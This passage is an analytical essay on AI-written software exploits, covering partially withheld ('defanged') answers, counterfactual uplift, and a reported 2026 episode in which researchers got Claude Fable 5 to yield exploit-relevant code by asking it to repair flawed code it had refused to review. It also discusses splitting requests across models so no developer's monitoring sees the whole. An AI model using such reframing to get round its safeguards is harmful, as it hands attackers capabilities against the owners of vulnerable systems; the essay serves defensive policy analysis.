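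The companies have mostly responded by giving more people access. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced access to the model through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, and a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. Access tiers followed in October, but Anthropic still warns approved users that its classifiers may block work their tier allows.

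Wider access helps organisations more than individuals, since a small firm or a lone researcher may struggle to provide the evidence that the higher tiers require. According to The Vanguard USA, some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue, a lower tier, put them at a disadvantage against attackers. An attacker can download an open-weight model, which anyone can run and modify on their own computer, and remove its safeguards.

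## How much a defanged answer protects when other models can complete it

Someone who gets a defanged exploit from one AI model can take it to another, perhaps an open-weight model without safeguards. Sceptics of defanging therefore argue that leaving something out of an answer achieves little. Their argument has two premises:

1. The answer already contains the hard part of the attack.
2. The missing part is easy to write or available elsewhere.

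If both are true, the omission adds little protection.

### Testing the premises

How well the premises hold depends on what the model left out.

| Limit | Is the hard part in the answer? | Is the missing part easy or available elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless payload | Yes | Yes, and criminals often have a payload already |
| Kill switch, or a target address that is only a setting | Yes | Yes, the user edits or deletes a line |
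| Memory addresses that fit one machine | Mostly | Sometimes, but the user needs details of every new target |
| Deliberate error | Yes | Usually, if the error produces a message |
| Withheld step | Depends on the step | Only if somebody has published it or a model can work it out |
| Crash only | No | Only if the user has an expert or a very capable model |
| Delay until most users have patched | No, because there is no answer yet | Depends on how well a model can work from the patch |

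Sceptics are right that leaving out the payload or adding a condition protects little, because even a weak model can write a payload or delete a condition. Stopping at a crash protects much more, because most of the work of building the exploit is still to be done. A strong second model could do that work, but it could probably also start from the patch, so the user would hardly need the first answer.

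A second model can make an omission pointless in two ways. A weak model may finish an answer that was nearly complete, in which case the first developer could have prevented harm by withholding more. Or the second model may be strong enough to write the whole exploit itself, and then the first developer's answer makes little difference with or without the omission.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that two models together could produce harmful output, including insecure code, much more often than either could alone. They tested models from early 2024 on artificial programming tasks, with another AI model as judge. The exploit-writing tests of 2025 and 2026 measured each model separately, so they do not show whether this result holds for current models. Linder and colleagues cite a real attack, GTG-1002, as evidence that requests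 which each contribute little can add up to a serious attack. This supports the result only indirectly, because GTG-1002 was not a test of combining a safe model with an unsafe one.

### Counterfactual uplift

Counterfactual uplift is what an answer adds beyond what the user could have obtained without it. Anthropic uses this idea in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic adds up scores for four things:

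- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, which it calls capability gain;
- how many different targets and kinds of attack it works on;
- how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could learn of it.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest rating.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time would have scored high on capability gain, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even though the model's behaviour is the same, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

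Similarly, if another model can already write a complete exploit for the museum's badge program, a defanged version without the ASLR bypass gives most attackers no uplift.

Developers can misuse this comparison. Suppose five companies each release a model that can write the museum exploit. Each can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing because the other four are available, yet together the five give a great deal to an attacker who had no such model before. The comparison also depends on who is asking, since a tool that an expert uses every day may be useless to a beginner who cannot install it.

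Anthropic's draft partly accounts for combinations. Reviewers may raise a jailbreak's final rating if combining it with other known jailbreaks creates a materially worse risk, but they may not lower the rating below the calculated level.

### Amazon's report on Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after a dispute largely about counterfactual uplift. Anthropic had released both models on June 9, and within days researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

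Amazon would not discuss the details. Katie Moussouris gives the fullest public description in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had sent her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, according to an extract quoted by Willison (2026).

The Amazon researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review this code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work. But as Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’*, a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same method to look for flaws.

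Accounts differ on how close the researchers came to an exploit:

- Moussouris said the test scripts "could be turned into proof of concept code", according to Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).
- The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter that summarized reporting by the Wall Street Journal, wrote that the researchers had not shown that Fable would produce functional exploit code.
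- Anthropic said on June 30 that the model had, in one case, produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

All three accounts could be true if the code was a PoC that still needed work before anyone could attack with it. None of them includes how much work remained, so they aren't enough to judge the danger.

### The export controls

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the findings. The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to examine them, and the NSA concluded that someone could indeed strip away Fable's safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*.

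On the evening of June 12, the US government banned foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. Sacks argued that a bypass giving access to a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered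 export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic said that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

They also disagree about the bypass. In its account of the administration's concerns, Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Amodei told officials the bypass was narrow.

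Officials may have had other reasons to act. Semafor reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that the White House suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this in the conversations about the jailbreak. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* cites a source who told Axios that the escalation may have had more to do with strained relations between Anthropic and the government than with the security risk.

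### Anthropic's claim about weaker models

Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It said that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same flaws. It also tried to reproduce the one exploit demonstration with eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and said that all eight succeeded. If so, the demonstration gave attackers almost no help they couldn't have got from other models.

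Anthropic had an interest in the outcome of these tests because it wanted its models back on sale. It ran the tests itself and has not said how many attempts the tested models had or what instructions they received.

Some outside experts support part of the claim. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. According to Kahn, they argued that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Kimi could review code for flaws in much the same way. But Moussouris, who also signed, wrote that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report, so their letter is not an independent check of it. Andrew Morris of the security company GreyNoise also said that many other models could supply the same information, according to The AI Daily Brief. These statements concern finding flaws, and none describes an independent attempt to reproduce the exploit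 demonstration.

The NSA's finding and Anthropic's account address different questions, though they seem to contradict each other. The NSA concluded that someone could remove the safeguards, while Anthropic compared one result of removing them with what other models could produce. Both may be right, because a bypass can work perfectly and still yield only what a weaker model would have given.

Even an accurate comparison would cover only one exploit. Haiku 4.5 gained no control over V8 on any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, so its success here suggests that the demonstration was easy. Its success does not show what Fable would have produced on a harder flaw through the same bypass. Amazon's report does not show this either, because the researchers tested only known and planted flaws. The other five companies may have found something more serious, but Fox Business gives no details of their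 work.

### The return of Fable 5

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. It said the model might still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but that this would be too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic also said that researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. This reported finding does not confirm that weaker models could reproduce the exploit.

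AWS also endorsed the changes. Its *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* says the improved model does not give adversaries "significant new security capabilities", but does not say whether the original version did.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's figure is evidence against the first prediction, at least for this one technique. The second was partly right, since Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would interrupt harmless programming work more often. In a later post, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails".

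The new classifier may have achieved little against this particular exploit. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the eight models Anthropic says could write the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8 also refuses, the user still gets the code.

### A calculation with 1,000 misusers

A simple measure of protection compares the people who succeed with defanged code to those who would succeed with complete code:

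Protection = 1 − (people who end with a usable exploit from defanged code ÷ people who would from complete code)

Protection is 100 percent if defanging stops everyone and zero if it stops nobody.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people want to misuse an exploit, and all of them could use it if it were complete. The model leaves out one step. All 50 experts restore the step, as do 60 percent of the 150 people with intermediate skill and 2 percent of the 800 novices. A second model then becomes available, and with its help 40 percent of those who failed can restore the step.

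| Group | People | Succeed alone | Succeed with the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Intermediates | 150 | 90 | 114 |
| Novices | 800 | 16 | about 330 |
| Total | 1,000 | 156 | about 494 |

Without the second model, protection is 1 − 156/1,000, or 84 percent. With it, protection falls to 51 percent.

More than nine in ten of the people who succeed only with the second model's help are novices, so the result depends heavily on how well it helps them. A novice may not know what to ask for or how to set up a test machine. If only 10 percent of the novices who failed without the model succeeded with it, but still 40 percent of the intermediates, protection would be 74 percent.

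The calculation also assumes that everyone works alone. If one of the 156 people who succeed unaided publishes the finished exploit, protection may fall to almost nothing.

### Weighting the misusers by harm

Counting people treats a novice who defaces one website the same as an expert who shuts down a hospital. Suppose instead that experts would cause 80 percent of the harm with complete code, intermediates 15 percent and novices 5 percent. Each group's harm shrinks in proportion to the number of its members who fail. The share of the original harm that remains is then:

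- Without a second model: 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.891
- With a second model: 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.76 + 0.05 × 0.412 = 0.935

The omission stops 84 percent of the people but none of the experts, so it reduces harm by only 11 percent, or 7 percent once the second model is available.

The outcome is very different if novices cause the largest share of the harm. If experts caused 20 percent of it, intermediates 30 percent and novices 50 percent, the omission would reduce harm by 61 percent without a second model and by 37 percent with one. Whether defanging is worthwhile therefore depends more on who causes the harm than on how many people it stops.

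Linder and colleagues believe that the risk often lies with a few highly capable attackers, who can find, adapt or build their own tools. They add that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage. They cite other publications for this and did not measure it themselves. The second claim does not prove the first, because a beginner with somebody else's finished exploit might carry out one of the most damaging attacks. The history of Hidden Tear fits their view better, since inexperienced criminals produced many versions of that ransomware but often infected few people.

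If experts do cause most of the harm, refusing to answer at all also prevents only part of it. Suppose that 40 of the 50 experts would have written the exploit without the model's help, and nobody else could have. A complete refusal would then leave 64 percent of the original harm (0.80 × 40/50), a reduction of 36 percent. The defanged answer's 11 percent reduction is nearly a third of that, which is a fairer comparison than with preventing all the harm. This comparison ignores second models, which might also help people who received no answer.

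### Time to patch

The formula counts someone who needs a month to restore an exploit the same as someone who needs an hour. The difference matters for an N-day because organisations fixed about half of their vulnerable systems in the first month, according to Kenna.

In the invented case, suppose the successful intermediates and novices each need a month and the experts need a day. If half the targets have installed the patch by the end of that month, the delayed attackers can do half as much damage. The omission would then reduce harm by about 15 percent instead of 11. A second model that finished the exploit in an afternoon would remove most of this benefit.

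Delay can also give defenders time before other models catch up. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that Anthropic, when it launched Fable 5, predicted rivals could release models of the same class with fewer protections within six to 12 months. Moussouris likewise expected many models beyond the reach of US export controls to match Fable and Mythos within months. Until then, a step that only the strongest models can supply is hard to get elsewhere, and approved defenders can use those models to find and fix flaws. One reason AWS gives for the guardrails is that organisations should have the chance to protect themselves before adversaries gain the same abilities.

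This argument applies only if defenders have access. During the dispute, the export controls took Mythos away from the organisations that were using it to fix flaws, while other models stayed online.

### Unskilled misusers

Defenders of defanging also point out that most people who might misuse an exploit have little skill. In the invented case, the omission stops 784 of the 800 novices when they have no second model. The harm they would have caused is a small part of the total, but it matters to their victims. Experts may have no interest in a local museum, so the share of novices an omission stops is a better measure of the museum's risk than the 11 percent figure.

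Anthropic's jailbreak scale gives this benefit less weight because its measure of capability gain depends partly on whether a technique helps experts as well as novices. That is reasonable if experts cause most of the harm, but a developer who looked only at experts would see little value in an omission that prevents hundreds of minor attacks.

The number of novices also makes the quality of weak models important. A chatbot that can replace a payload would help Sundown's operators little, since they could do that without AI, but it would help someone who has never written a program much more. A harmless payload may therefore have given some protection against complete beginners in the past, but a weak model now removes that protection.

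### More requests, more chances of detection

Someone who has to restore the missing part of an exploit usually needs to make more requests, and each one gives an AI developer another chance to notice the misuse. Anthropic relies on these chances as well as on its classifiers. It keeps Fable users' data for 30 days so that its staff can look for misuse afterwards and shut down successful attacks.

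If a developer has a probability p of noticing each request, and the chances are independent, the probability of noticing at least one of n requests is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a developer has a 5 percent chance of catching a misuser on each request, it would catch 40 percent of misusers who make ten requests. In practice the chances are not independent, because a misuser who hides the purpose of one request well will probably hide the next one too. Additional requests therefore raise the chance of catching a misuser by less than the formula predicts.

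Using a second model weakens this safeguard further. The first company may see only an ordinary question about a flaw, and the second only a request to finish some code. Even a company that reviews a user's requests together cannot see those sent to a competitor unless the companies share information. After the dispute, Anthropic promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, which might help connect such cases. If the attacker runs the second model on their own computer, nobody can monitor its use.

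### Refusals and failures by the second model

The second model may also refuse, or it may try and fail. Refusal is a limited obstacle, since a user can switch models or remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Failure is a bigger obstacle if the missing part is hard. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, solved almost none of the ExploitGym tasks.

Claims that freely available models have caught up also need checking. After the export controls, a Wall Street Journal headline said that China had matched Anthropic in cybersecurity. In *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, mtslive objects that the newspaper relied partly on a test that covered only one kind of website flaw. mtslive was not convinced that the fears about Fable 5 were well founded, so the objection was not an attempt to defend the ban.

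A developer whose model leaves out a hard step, such as an ASLR bypass, has to check whether the best model available to attackers can supply that step, and check again whenever a stronger one comes out.
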